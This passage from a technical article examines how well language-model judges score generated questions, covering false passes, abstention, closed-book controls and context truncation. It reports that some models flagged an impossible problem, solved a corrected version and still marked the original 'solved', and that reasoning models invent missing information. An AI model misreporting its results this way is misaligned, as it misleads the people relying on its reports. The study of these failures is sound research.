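| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
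| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions they could not answer, the models' grades were not much better than chance. The samples are small, and GPT-4o's kappa of 0.16 has a margin of error of 0.14, but agreement fell clearly for four of the five models. It recovered once the models could see a correct answer (last column), which is evidence against the explanation that answers to hard questions are harder for anybody to grade. Having GPT-4o write its own answer first and grade against that did not help (kappa 0.13). The small Qwen model graded better with a correct answer than GPT-4o did without one.

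These judges are older models, and they graded answers, whereas the judge of a generated question has to find the answer. But they had trouble with the same step, working out the answer, and a model that can't do that can't tell whether the reference answer fits the question.

When the task is to score questions, showing the judge the reference answer is risky because nobody yet knows whether that answer is right. Krumdick and colleagues also tried giving the models subtly wrong reference answers. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement with the experts fell to 0.21, from 0.46 with no reference answer. In most cases the models accepted the wrong answer, although a few identified the error and overrode it. A judge that relies on the reference answer in this way would pass many questions whose reference answer is wrong.

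Model-written reference answers can often be wrong. GPT-4 wrote the 40 reference answers that came with the mathematics and reasoning questions, and 15 of them had a wrong result or faulty reasoning. A clear question with a wrong reference answer counts as broken in the formula, but the fix is to correct the answer, so it makes sense to check the answer before blaming the generator's wording.

Competence also varies with language. For *VākQA*, Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026) collected 2,001 quiz questions in Telugu, a major South Indian language. Five native speakers rated 400 model-written answers from 1 to 5, and four models rated the same answers by comparing them with the correct ones. The Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, around 0.80 for the versions of Gemma 3 with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, and 0.57 for the version with 4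 billion.

Some of the errors had nothing to do with knowledge. One model answered a question about the date of World Meteorological Day with "March 23" in Telugu, while the reference answer spelled out the number. Gemini gave the answer 5 points and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma gave it 1. When this Gemma model replaced Gemini as the rater of all 2,001 answers, 46% of the scores went down and 21% went up. Gemini had written those answers, so bias toward its own answers may explain part of the shift.

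The models also differed widely in how well they answered Telugu questions, which is closer to what a judge of generated questions has to do. Gemini rated the answers on the same scale. Its own answers averaged 3.63, and those of the three Gemma models averaged 2.55, 2.01 and 1.43, from largest model to smallest. The models had no text to read, so the scores partly reflect what each had memorized.

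Translating the questions for the judge is a risky way around this. When a program translated them into English, the smallest Gemma model's score rose from 1.43 to between 1.84 and 1.96, depending on the program, while Gemini's fell from 3.63 to between 2.74 and 3.05. Translation can also break a sound question. Gemini correctly named India's Aryabhata when asked in Telugu for "our country's first satellite", but answered "Sputnik" to the English version, which no longer pointed to India. A developer who saw only the English result might blame the generator for an ambiguity that the translation introduced.

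### Asking the judge for the cause

The easiest way to interpret a failure would be to ask the judge whether the question was faulty or just too difficult. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested 18 models on this distinction with UA-Bench, a set of more than 3,500 questions. Some have a definite answer but are very hard, such as mathematics olympiad problems or questions that normally require a web search. Others have no definite answer, such as school mathematics problems from which a necessary number was removed. For each question, a model had to give an answer, label the question unclear or incomplete, or label it fine but beyond the model's abilities.

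Ren and colleagues give each model two scores. Both use only the unanswerable questions and those answerable ones that the model failed to solve. Data-uncertain F1 measures how well the model recognises faulty questions. Suppose that it blames the question in a share u of the unanswerable cases, and also, wrongly, in a share w of the answerable ones it failed. Recall is then u and precision is u / (u + w), and the harmonic mean of the two simplifies to

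data-uncertain F1 = 2u / (1 + u + w)

Model-uncertain F1 measures how well the model recognises its own limits. If it admits them in a share m of the answerable questions it failed, and also, wrongly, in a share n of the unanswerable ones, then

model-uncertain F1 = 2m / (1 + m + n)

Both scores use shares instead of counts so that the larger group of questions doesn't dominate. Confident wrong answers also lower the scores, because they reduce u and m.

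In an invented example, a model attributes the failure to the question in 80% of the unanswerable cases and in 60% of its own failures. It attributes the failure to its own limits in 20% of its own failures and in 10% of the unanswerable cases. Its data-uncertain F1 is 1.6/2.4 ≈ 67% and its model-uncertain F1 is 0.4/1.3 ≈ 31%. A model that always attributed the failure to the question would have the same data-uncertain F1, since 2/(1 + 1 + 1) is also 67%, but its model-uncertain F1 would be 0. A data-uncertain F1 in the sixties is therefore not very informative about a model unless its model-uncertain F1 is also high.

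The table shows some results on the mathematics problems. Accuracy is the share of answerable problems that the model solved.

| Model | Accuracy | Data-uncertain F1 | Model-uncertain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.1% | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.5% | 82.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.6% | 60.2% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.8% | 57.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, standard version | 78.9% | 70.4% | 84.8% |
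| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 80.0% | 68.1% | 0.0% |

A model's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it could tell a flawed question from a limit in its own ability. GPT-4o solved the fewest problems in the table but did well on both scores, beating Gemini 3 Flash, which solved the most. Results were weaker on questions that require knowledge instead of calculation. Gemini 3 Flash had a data-uncertain F1 of 72.0% there but a model-uncertain F1 of only 29.0%, and the small Qwen3-8B had 69.8% and 4.0%.

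The two versions of Qwen3-235B differ most. The reasoning version, which works through a problem at length before answering, solved slightly more problems than the standard one but almost never reported that a problem was beyond its ability. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on solvable problems leads such models to expect a solution, so when they fail to find one, they judge the problem to be faulty.

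The pattern has exceptions. The reasoning version of Qwen3 had the lower model-uncertain F1 at all five sizes on the mathematics problems, but the higher one at three of the five sizes on the knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini also reasons at length, and its 89.5% was the best result. The tendency to blame the question seems to come from how developers train particular models and is not an inevitable result of reasoning.

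When a model fails a question, it can give a plausible but wrong explanation. One question asks which joke an editor removed from the Wikipedia page "Dragon" on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague or impossible to verify. Models can also mistake a flaw in the question for a limit of their own. One mathematics problem gives a worker's output only relative to a colleague's, which it omits. Some models introduced symbols for the missing amount, then attributed their failure to their own lack of ability.

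Training can reduce these errors. Ren and colleagues wrote 5,000 training problems, some with missing information and some deliberately too hard. They rewarded a model for correct answers and correct explanations, and penalised most other responses. On the mathematics problems, the model-uncertain F1 of Qwen3-8B's reasoning version rose from 18.7% to 60.8%, and its accuracy barely changed.

A judge of generated questions has an advantage over the models in this test because it has the text and can check whether a fact is there. More capable models have also come out since. But higher accuracy did not come with more correct attribution in these results, so a developer can't assume that a stronger judge gives better explanations. It would be safer to test the judge on some questions with known faults first, and to treat its explanations as hints until then.

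### Separating the causes by experiment

Rerunning the failed questions under different conditions can give better evidence than the judge's own explanation. The most obvious change is a stronger judge. Only the failures need a second run, which keeps the cost down.

In the earlier example, the weaker judge failed 275 of 1,000 questions, 95 broken and 180 sound. Suppose a stronger judge, which solves 98% of sound questions overall and passes 5% of broken ones, tries these 275 again. If the two judges' mistakes were unrelated, it would pass about 176 of the 180 sound questions, and about 96% of the remaining failures would be broken. In practice, the sound questions that the first judge failed are harder than average. If the stronger judge solved only 80% of them, about 126 failures would remain, and around 71% of those would be broken, which is still twice the original 35%.

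When a question fails the first judge but passes a second, this suggests a weakness in the first judge. A few of these passes will be false, though, so the two judges combined are more lenient than either alone. If each judge passes 5% of broken questions, together they will pass up to 10%. A developer who uses a second judge to recheck one generator's failed questions needs to do the same for every generator in the comparison.

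*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that stronger models still show some preference for longer answers and for answers in a particular position when grading text, though less than weaker models do. Sometimes no stronger judge exists, because the generator is already one of the best models available. For the related task of evaluating models, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

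Another option is to have the same judge answer the question several times, with the temperature above 0. Three patterns are worth looking for:

- The judge gives the intended answer in some attempts and makes obvious slips in others. The question is then probably sound but hard for this judge.
- It gives the same unintended answer every time. The question probably asks for something else, as "Whose wife was Töregene Khatun?" does when the reference answer is Töregene. A fixed misunderstanding on the judge's part would look the same, so it helps to try a model from a different company.
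- It gives several different answers, each with some support in the text. The question is then probably ambiguous.

The judge's repeated attempts at a question should inform the diagnosis, not the score. If a judge solves a hard but sound question 30% of the time, it has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. But if it gives the intended answer to a broken question 5% of the time, that question also has a 40% chance of passing in ten attempts.

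The patterns are also less clear in practice than the list suggests, because a guessing judge may give as many different answers as one facing an ambiguous question. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much this matters. They wrote 539 questions with a single correct answer, then made an ambiguous version of each by removing key information. They had five models answer the questions and tested how well 16 methods predicted which responses were wrong. The right response to an ambiguous question was to ask for clarification. They scored each method's ranking of the responses from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (the best possible ranking).

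A method based on how well repeated answers agree scored 0.51 on the clear questions alone and 0.36 when the ambiguous ones were mixed in. All 16 methods got worse, and the best score in the mixed test was 0.45. The models had no text to consult, so disagreement may be more informative when models have one. Even so, repeated attempts are better at showing that something is wrong than what is wrong, and they can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* likewise found that repeated samples add little when their errors are correlated.

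The remaining test is to give the judge only the part of the text that the generator used, often a sentence or two. If the judge now gives the intended answer, the question makes sense in relation to its source, and the rest of the text caused the failure. The judge may have overlooked the relevant sentence among many others, or the rest of the text may contain a second good answer, as it can for "When did he die?" A developer can find out which by looking up the judge's original answer in the full text. If it is another man's date of death, the question is ambiguous for anyone who reads the whole paragraph. If nothing in the text supports it, the judge made a mistake.

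If the judge still fails when given only the short passage, the failure can't be due to trouble finding the right sentence. The question may be broken, the reference answer may be wrong, or working out the answer from the passage may be too hard for this judge, for example if it requires a calculation. This test depends on knowing which sentences the generator used, so it helps to save them when the questions are written.

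A person then has to read the questions that still fail, which in the example above would be about 126 instead of 1,000. They would miss the few broken questions that one of the judges had passed.

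## When the judge answers a broken question

A broken question that passes is harder to catch than a sound one that fails, because nobody rereads the questions that the judge answered correctly. The share of broken questions that pass, f in the formula above, depends on how easily the judge can reach the reference answer from a question that doesn't properly ask for it.

### How a bad question leads to the intended answer

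The judge sometimes answers a badly written question as if it were well formed. Mohammadshahi and colleagues looked for cases in which RQUGE scores and human ratings strongly disagreed. In one case, RQUGE gave "cost of wooden shutters" 4.81 out of 5, though the human raters gave it only 1.66 out of 3 for grammar. The judge presumably treated it as "What do wooden shutters cost?", and the passage gives a price range. A careful reader could do the same, so the question is answerable despite its grammar.

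The question "how long is a full moon" is a real example of a false pass. It scored 4.95, but the raters gave it the lowest possible marks for answerability and relevance. The passage gives the length of a full lunar cycle as about 29.5 days, but adds that a full moon is an instant and has no length. Mohammadshahi and colleagues attribute the error to a lack of background knowledge, but the passage states the fact outright, so careful reading would have been enough to avoid it.

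A judge can also succeed by matching words. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that if every question in a test has an answer in the text, a model only has to pick the phrase that seems most related to the question and never has to check that the text supports the answer. One of their passages mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling, followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. Asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", a model that matches keywords and looks for the name of a law will answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

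Generated questions are particularly prone to this. A generator that starts from the reference answer "Bald Eagle Protection Act" could easily write that question, and the guess would count as a pass. Even a generator that gets the facts wrong usually asks for the right type of answer. If the passage contains only one person, date or law, the question-answering model can find the answer from the type alone.

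A question can also give away its own answer. The text search suggested earlier finds an answer that appears word for word in the question, but misses one that the judge has to work out. In an example from Madiraju (2026), *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, a model is asked how many settlements the Normans controlled and replies that the passage doesn't include this information. When it is asked for the total population "given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants", it answers 4,800, although both numbers in the question are invented.

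Madiraju tested this on school mathematics problems with four small and medium-sized models. He added an invented premise to each problem, either a usable one, such as a price, or a useless one, such as a birthplace. The models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to flag the question as unanswerable when the premise was usable than when it was useless. The gap was smaller for the larger models but did not disappear. The models had no instruction to reject invented premises, so accepting one was a reasonable way to read the question. A judge of generated questions needs that instruction, because a generator can put an invented fact in a question.

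Finally, the judge may simply remember the answer from its training and not need the text at all.

### Testing the metric on damaged questions

Mohammadshahi and colleagues also measured how well RQUGE separates good questions from damaged ones. They built 2,500 variants of human-written SQuAD questions. Half were paraphrases, which should score well. For the other half, a program added a negation or antonym, changed a pronoun's gender, or swapped a name or number for another from the passage.

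They report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots s against f for every possible cut-off score. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen damaged question, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three paraphrases score 4.9, 4.5 and 2.0, and two damaged questions score 4.7 and 1.5. The paraphrase scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. A perfect metric has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that the damaged question usually scores higher.

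The table compares RQUGE with BLEU and with BLEURT, a model trained to imitate human ratings of how similar two texts are.

| Damage | Damaged questions | RQUGE | BLEURT | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1,000 | 0.759 | 0.690 | 0.241 |
| Reversed gender | 150 | 0.371 | 0.240 | 0.219 |
| Swapped name or number | 100 | 0.570 | 0.489 | 0.241 |
| All | 1,250 | 0.715 | 0.632 | 0.239 |

RQUGE did best overall, but four-fifths of the damaged questions were negations, its strongest category. Its average is only 0.57 when the three categories are weighted equally.

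The result for swapped names is the most worrying, because an answer-based metric should be good at catching this fault, yet RQUGE barely beat chance. In one example, the program changed a question about plague deaths in Italy to ask about Prussia. The passage gives a separate figure for each, so a competent judge would answer with Prussia's figure instead of Italy's, and the question would fail. In another, the program changed "the Kuznets curve" to "the Piketty curve" in a question about inequality. The passage says that the economist Thomas Piketty disputes the Kuznets hypothesis, but the question still scored 4.65 out of 5.

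The figure of 0.371 for reversed gender is less bad than it looks, because many of these questions are clumsy but still answerable. A typical one was "What did Joseph Haas say in hers email?" The judge can ignore the wrong pronoun and give the intended answer, and a human reader would also understand the question. Some paraphrases, meanwhile, probably lost part of the original meaning and scored lower. An answer-based metric isn't designed to penalise clumsy wording.

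### The "no answer" option

A generative judge can decline to answer if its prompt allows it, as in *PeerQA*, but an extractive judge needs an extra "no answer" output. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (Aperstein, Gottlib and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model such as BERT scores "no answer" alongside the possible answer spans and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The developer can make the judge decline whenever the probability of "no answer" exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold reduces false passes but also makes the judge decline sound questions more often.

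Rajpurkar and colleagues created SQuAD 2.0 to test whether models know when to decline. They paid people to write 53,775 questions that a paragraph could not answer but seemed to. Each had to fit the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. The researchers then examined 100 of these questions:

| Reason the question has no answer | Share |
|---|---|
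| Swapped name, number or date | 21% |
| Antonym | 20% |
| Condition that rules out what the text describes | 15% |
| Added or removed negation | 9% |
| Condition that nothing in the text meets | 4% |
| Other information missing from the text | 24% |
| None (the question was answerable after all) | 7% |

The best model in 2018 reached an F1 of 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 89.5 for people. A model of the same design had scored 85.8 on the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer. When people or models wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible wrong answer. A judge will therefore wrongly pass fewer broken questions than it answers, since some of its guesses will miss the reference answer.

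Unanswerable questions made by a program were much easier to spot than those written by people. The best F1 was 83.0 when the researchers paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article, compared with 67.6 for the human-written ones. This supports the earlier caution about estimating f from mismatched passages.

Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, ran more recent models on 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, about half of them unanswerable. All the models could decline by returning an empty answer.

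| Model | Answered an unanswerable question | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.1% | 2.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 39.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 3.3% |

The stronger models answered far fewer unanswerable questions and declined only slightly more answerable ones. Training helped as much as model size. After being trained on 87,000 SQuAD 2.0 examples, the small Llama model answered only 11.9% of the unanswerable questions, and the large one 5.4%. However, the training examples had the same kinds of fault as the questions in this collection, and a question generator may produce other kinds.

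The figures for Gemini and Claude may make them look worse than they are. Sekharan and colleagues had another model, gpt-6-luna, check the two models' answers to the supposedly unanswerable questions, and it accepted over 90% as complete and supported by the passage. Errors in the collection could explain part of this. If 7% of the 5,010 unanswerable questions really have an answer, as in the 2018 sample, then about 350 are answerable, compared with the 426 that Claude answered. The models may also make the same mistakes, in which case using a second model to check a judge's passes would miss many of the false ones.

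### Is a stronger judge safer?

The results above and the earlier yes/no test both suggest that a more capable judge produces fewer false passes. In the yes/no test, GPT-4 passed far fewer broken questions than GPT-3.5. However, a more capable judge could also produce more false passes, because it is better at guessing what a faulty question was meant to ask. Other studies have found more mixed results.

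*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of many kinds. Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters declined to answer about equally often. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the versions without it. The reasoning models often made up the missing information, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

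Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models, reports similar results from BullshitBench, a set of 100 nonsense questions that use real technical terms. Models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions. Larger models tended to do better, but more reasoning often made the results worse. The biggest differences were between companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91%, GPT-5.4 48% and the very large DeepSeek V3.2 only 13%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models grading the responses, which may have raised its score. Both tests differ somewhat from the judge's task, since many of the questions come without a text to check.

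In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with one valid problem and one made physically impossible by changing a single value or assumption. Across 14 models, those that solved more problems generally also rejected more impossible ones, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra rejected all 30. But there were large exceptions. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 separate valid problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7.

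Three other recent models together failed to reject an impossible problem 12 times. In 11 of these cases, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version of the problem and still reported the original as "solved". A judge that did this with a generated question would often produce the reference answer, and a program that reads only the answer would record a pass.

Earlier papers also report this behaviour. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), five models mentioned the problem in 42% to 70% of their wrong answers to unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable and still answer it.

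Giving the judge a separate place to report a fault therefore helps. Yang and Wang tried this with four Claude models. They replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked each model to name the defect type and give a reason. In the table, a pair counts as fully correct if the model solved the valid problem and rejected the impossible one.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs fully correct |
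|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

Three models gained a lot overall, but Sonnet 5.5, which already rejected most impossible problems, lost slightly. Results can also vary between runs. With the original wording, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs but only 12 in the run shown here, so a single test of a judge may give a poor estimate of its f.

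Warning a weak judge about faults can do more harm. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B never flagged a false premise when the prompt only asked for an answer. When told to point out false assumptions, it flagged 74% of the questions with a false premise, but also 57% of the sound ones. One of its objections was that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. The model would therefore let through 43% of sound questions and 26% of broken ones, a difference of only 17 points.

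### The closed-book control

When the judge knows an answer from its training, a pass is no evidence that the text contains that answer. The closed-book control tests for this by asking the judge the same questions without the text.

Säuberli and Clematide (2024), in *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, built a metric on this comparison. They use "answerability" for the share of correct responses with the text and "guessability" for the share without it:

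text informativity = answerability − guessability

The study used 50 simplified German news articles from an online language course, each with three multiple-choice questions written by people. GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote three more questions for each article. Both models then answered all the questions with and without the text, and six native speakers did the same for ten of the articles. The models and speakers judged each answer option true or false, so blind guessing would be right half the time. Text informativity would then be at most about 0.5, even for ideal questions.

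| Questions written by | Answered by people | Answered by GPT-4 | Answered by Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.294 | 0.267 | 0.216 |
| GPT-4 | 0.259 | 0.227 | 0.253 |
| Llama 2 | 0.187 | 0.129 | 0.160 |

GPT-4 gave more correct responses than the human readers both with and without the text, so either score alone would have overestimated human performance. Subtracting one score from the other removed much of this advantage, and GPT-4 ranked the three writers in the same order as the human readers did. The gap between human-written and GPT-4-written questions is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap.

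The easiest questions to guess were about well-known events, which are common in news articles. Questions such as "What does the text say about ...?" were harder, because several options could be plausible. The human readers' ratings of question quality had no clear relation to how easy the questions were to guess. They gave GPT-4's questions the most top marks, even though these were easier to guess than the human-written ones.

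Guessing is also a problem with open questions. In *Can LLMs Design Good Questions Based on Context?*, an early version of the Berkeley study mentioned above, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each write 1,024 questions about 256 Wikipedia paragraphs. The answers were usually satisfactory when the paragraph was provided, but about three quarters of the questions could still be properly answered without it. The models had been told to write self-contained questions that never mention the text, which makes the questions clearer on their own but probably easier to answer from memory.

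One of their examples shows why the closed-book answers also need to be compared with a reference answer. The question asks about the significance of the gold dollars that the Dahlonega mint produced in 1860. With the text, the model answered that only 1,566 were minted, making them great rarities. Without it, the model said they were among the last coins minted there before the Civil War. Both answers got the top rating of 5, although the second missed the main fact in the passage. The model may therefore be able to answer fewer than three-quarters of the questions as intended without the text.

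The control matters more with a stronger judge. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), background text raised the accuracy of smaller models by 15 to 30 points, but raised the accuracy of the leading models by only 2 to 8. The leading models could probably answer many of the questions without it.

Suppose that a judge passes 90 of a generator's 100 questions with the text and 55 without it:

| | Passes without text | Fails without text | Total |
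|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with text | 53 | 37 | 90 |
| Fails with text | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The pass rate is 90%, but the text accounts for a gain of only 35 points. More than 35 questions may be sound, since many of the 53 that pass both times may be good questions about familiar facts, but the judge's answers don't show whether the text supports them. A second generator with pass rates of 80% with the text and 20% without it would score lower on the usual measure, but its gain would be 60 points.

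With multiple-choice questions, the judge gets some closed-book passes by luck. If each question has four options and the judge picks one at random when it doesn't know the answer, the share k of questions it knows satisfies k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.55. That gives k = 0.40, and lucky guesses make up the other 15 percentage points.

The closed-book prompt should require a guess, even if the main prompt allows "no answer". Otherwise, a cautious judge will decline questions it could have answered from memory, and the difference will look too large. Säuberli and Clematide asked which verdict was more likely based on general knowledge alone. Llama 2 still often replied that this was difficult to say without the text, so they compared the probabilities it assigned to the two verdicts.

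The control also misses false passes that depend on the text. A judge needs the passage to give the Bald Eagle Protection Act as the name of the 1937 treaty. It would probably fail that question without the text and pass with it, so the broken question would increase the difference just as a sound one does.

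## Texts longer than the judge can read

A judge can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The program running the judge usually truncates longer texts, dropping the part that doesn't fit, often without an error message. A sound question about the missing part then counts as a failure. If the judge can decline to answer, "no answer" is the right response to the text it received.

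Suppose that a document has 6,000 tokens and the judge has room for 500 of them. The judge sees one twelfth of the document, so if the questions are spread evenly, 11 out of 12 are about text it never receives. Suppose also that it passes 95% of the sound questions whose evidence it can see, and 5% of all other questions. Its pass rate on sound questions is then

s = 1/12 × 0.95 + 11/12 × 0.05 = 0.125

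and f is still 0.05. A generator whose questions are 90% sound scores about 12%, and one whose questions are 50% sound scores about 9%. If the judge could read the whole document, the scores would be 86% and 50%. Truncation shrinks a difference of 36 points to 3.

Truncating the text also favours generators that ask about the beginning. If a generator took all its questions from the first 500 tokens, it would score 50% even if half of them were broken, four times as much as the better generator above. This is a realistic danger, since *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, observes that a model asked to write questions about a whole document tends to ask about its opening pages. The report also gives an example of truncation going unnoticed. A common tool for rating the quality of web pages cuts its input, so its score for a 128,000-token document is based only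 on the first few hundred tokens.

### What the older judges can take in

UnifiedQAv2, the judge in RQUGE, has no simple limit on input length. Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi (*UnifiedQA-v2*, 2022) built it on the language model T5 and kept the settings of the original UnifiedQA. The original's settings file on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, gives a maximum length of 512 tokens. RQUGE joins the question and the text into one input, so a question of a dozen tokens would leave about 500 for the text, as in the example.

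But the 512-token limit is a setting that the program might not enforce. According to a forum answer in *Does T5 truncate input longer than 512 internally?*, T5 was trained mostly on inputs of 512 tokens but can process longer ones because it uses the distances between tokens instead of a fixed list of positions. In *How does the pipeline deal with too long sequences?*, a user gave a related model a research paper of about 10,000 tokens and asked "What's a transformer?" The program printed a warning, and the model gave a sensible answer. This shows that the model can run on long inputs, but not that it reads them well, since it could have found the answer near the start of the paper or learned it in training.

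Two developers could use the same judge on the same questions and get different scores if one's program cuts the text at 512 tokens and the other's sends all of it. A quick way to check whether a program cuts the text is to ask the judge a few easy questions about the last paragraph.

RQUGE's scorer has a stricter length limit because it is based on RoBERTa, which has a fixed set of 512 positions for input tokens. The passage comes last in the scorer's input, so truncation would remove passage text first. This probably does less harm, since Ho and colleagues found that language models compared short answers better without the passage.

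Newer models have much larger windows, but some texts still don't fit. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LongBench Pro*, tested 46 models on texts of up to about 256,000 tokens. They reserved part of each model's window for its reasoning and answer, and cut the middle out of any text too long for the rest. A model with a window of 128,000 tokens and 8,000 reserved for output can read 120,000 tokens, so it misses more than half of each of the longest texts.

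### Splitting the text into windows

Instead of truncating the 6,000-token document, a developer could split it into 12 windows of 500 tokens, ask the judge the same question about each one, and keep the answer closest to the reference answer. Every part of the document then gets read, but a broken question has 12 chances to pass instead of one. If the chance of a false pass is 5% in each window and the errors are independent, the overall chance is

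1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

Sound questions also get extra chances, which raises s to about 0.97. The difference s − f is then 0.51, compared with 0.90 for a judge that reads everything and 0.075 under truncation. The two generators in the example would score about 20 points apart. Splitting is therefore far better than truncating, but it gives a bad generator much too high a score.

Assuming independence is pessimistic for an extractive judge, which can copy the reference answer only from a window that contains it. If the answer is a date that appears once, only one window can produce a false pass and the risk stays near 5%, but if it is the main character of a biography, all 12 windows might produce one. An evaluator can easily count the windows that contain each reference answer and treat passes with high counts more cautiously.

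Another option is to keep the judge's highest-confidence answer, without looking at the reference answer. This avoids most of the extra false passes but adds false failures. If each of the 11 irrelevant windows has a 5% chance of producing a wrong answer with higher confidence than the right one, the right answer is kept 0.95¹¹ ≈ 57% of the time.

Both versions fail when the evidence is spread over several windows. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Which smart wearable was launched by a company based in Mumbai?" Answering it requires two sentences, one saying that Himalaya Inc. launched a wearable called FitBand and another saying that the company is based in Mumbai. If two such sentences can be anywhere in the document, the chance that they share a window is about one in twelve. Overlapping the windows helps when a boundary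 separates neighbouring sentences, but not when the sentences are pages apart.

Splitting can also hide the ambiguity of a question like "When did he die?", since each window may mention only one death.

### Searching for the relevant passages

A search program can pick out the parts of the text for the judge to read, which is called retrieval. It typically divides the text into chunks, represents the meaning of each chunk and of the question as a list of numbers, and returns the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. If the program finds all the necessary evidence for a share r of the sound questions, and the judge passes a share s of those, then roughly r × s of the sound questions pass. With r at 0.80 and s at 0.95, about 24% of sound questions fail, mostly because the search missed evidence.

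The value of r depends heavily on how many facts a question needs. Banerjee and colleagues used 2,255 questions about 609 news articles, and each question required two to four facts from different articles. They divided the articles into 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens. The ten top-ranked chunks included at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%.

Returning more chunks improves the results slowly. In a sample of 50 questions, ten chunks contained all the evidence for 28% of the questions, 50 chunks for 58%, and 200 chunks for 90%. But reading 200 chunks means reading about as much text as the search was meant to avoid.

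GPT-5 answered 60% of these 50 questions correctly from the ten best chunks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. When the researchers gave them all the relevant articles mixed with 20 others, the scores rose to 86%, 82% and 78%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of reading more, because the second test guaranteed that the right articles were included, while the first required a search through all 609. The retrieved evidence was complete for only 28% of the questions, so GPT-5 must have answered about a third of the 50 from partial evidence, memory or a guess. A correct answer after retrieval therefore doesn't show that the judge found everything the question depends on.

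Missed evidence is especially misleading when the judge can decline to answer. Banerjee and colleagues also tested questions about scientific papers, mixing the right paper with ten others. When five leading models read only the three paragraphs that a search program ranked highest, they declined 24% to 40% of the answerable questions. When they read all 11 papers, they declined 13% to 18%. The two methods had similar overall scores because the models reading only three paragraphs also declined more of the unanswerable questions, which was correct. A developer who looked only at the overall score would miss the error, and one who took refusals as a sign of broken questions would blame the generator for evidence the search program missed.

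Better search recovers part of the loss. In a larger test with 200 questions and about 280 papers, Banerjee and colleagues added each paper's title to its paragraphs before indexing them. The ten highest-ranked paragraphs then contained all the evidence for 61.0% of the questions, up from 43.5%, and GPT-5 declined to answer 20% of the answerable questions, down from 27%.

A reranker, a slower model that reads the question and a passage together, can help even more. In a text of one million characters and 5,671 lines, the researchers counted how many lines a search had to return to include the evidence for every test question. When the evidence was a single sentence that the question described fairly directly, the ordinary search needed 104 lines and the reranker needed one. For a harder set of questions that each required two sentences of evidence, they needed 920 and 149.

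### Judging relevance instead of answering

AURA-QG, K and colleagues' method for scoring questions without answering them, uses only this kind of search. It works on documents of any length because no model has to read the whole text.

The program first turns a PDF into plain text and removes headings, captions, tables and similar material. It then divides the rest into necessary and optional information units. The necessary units are single sentences and complete lists, which represent the main content. The optional units are groups of neighbouring sentences and individual list items, which give the search more ways to match a question.

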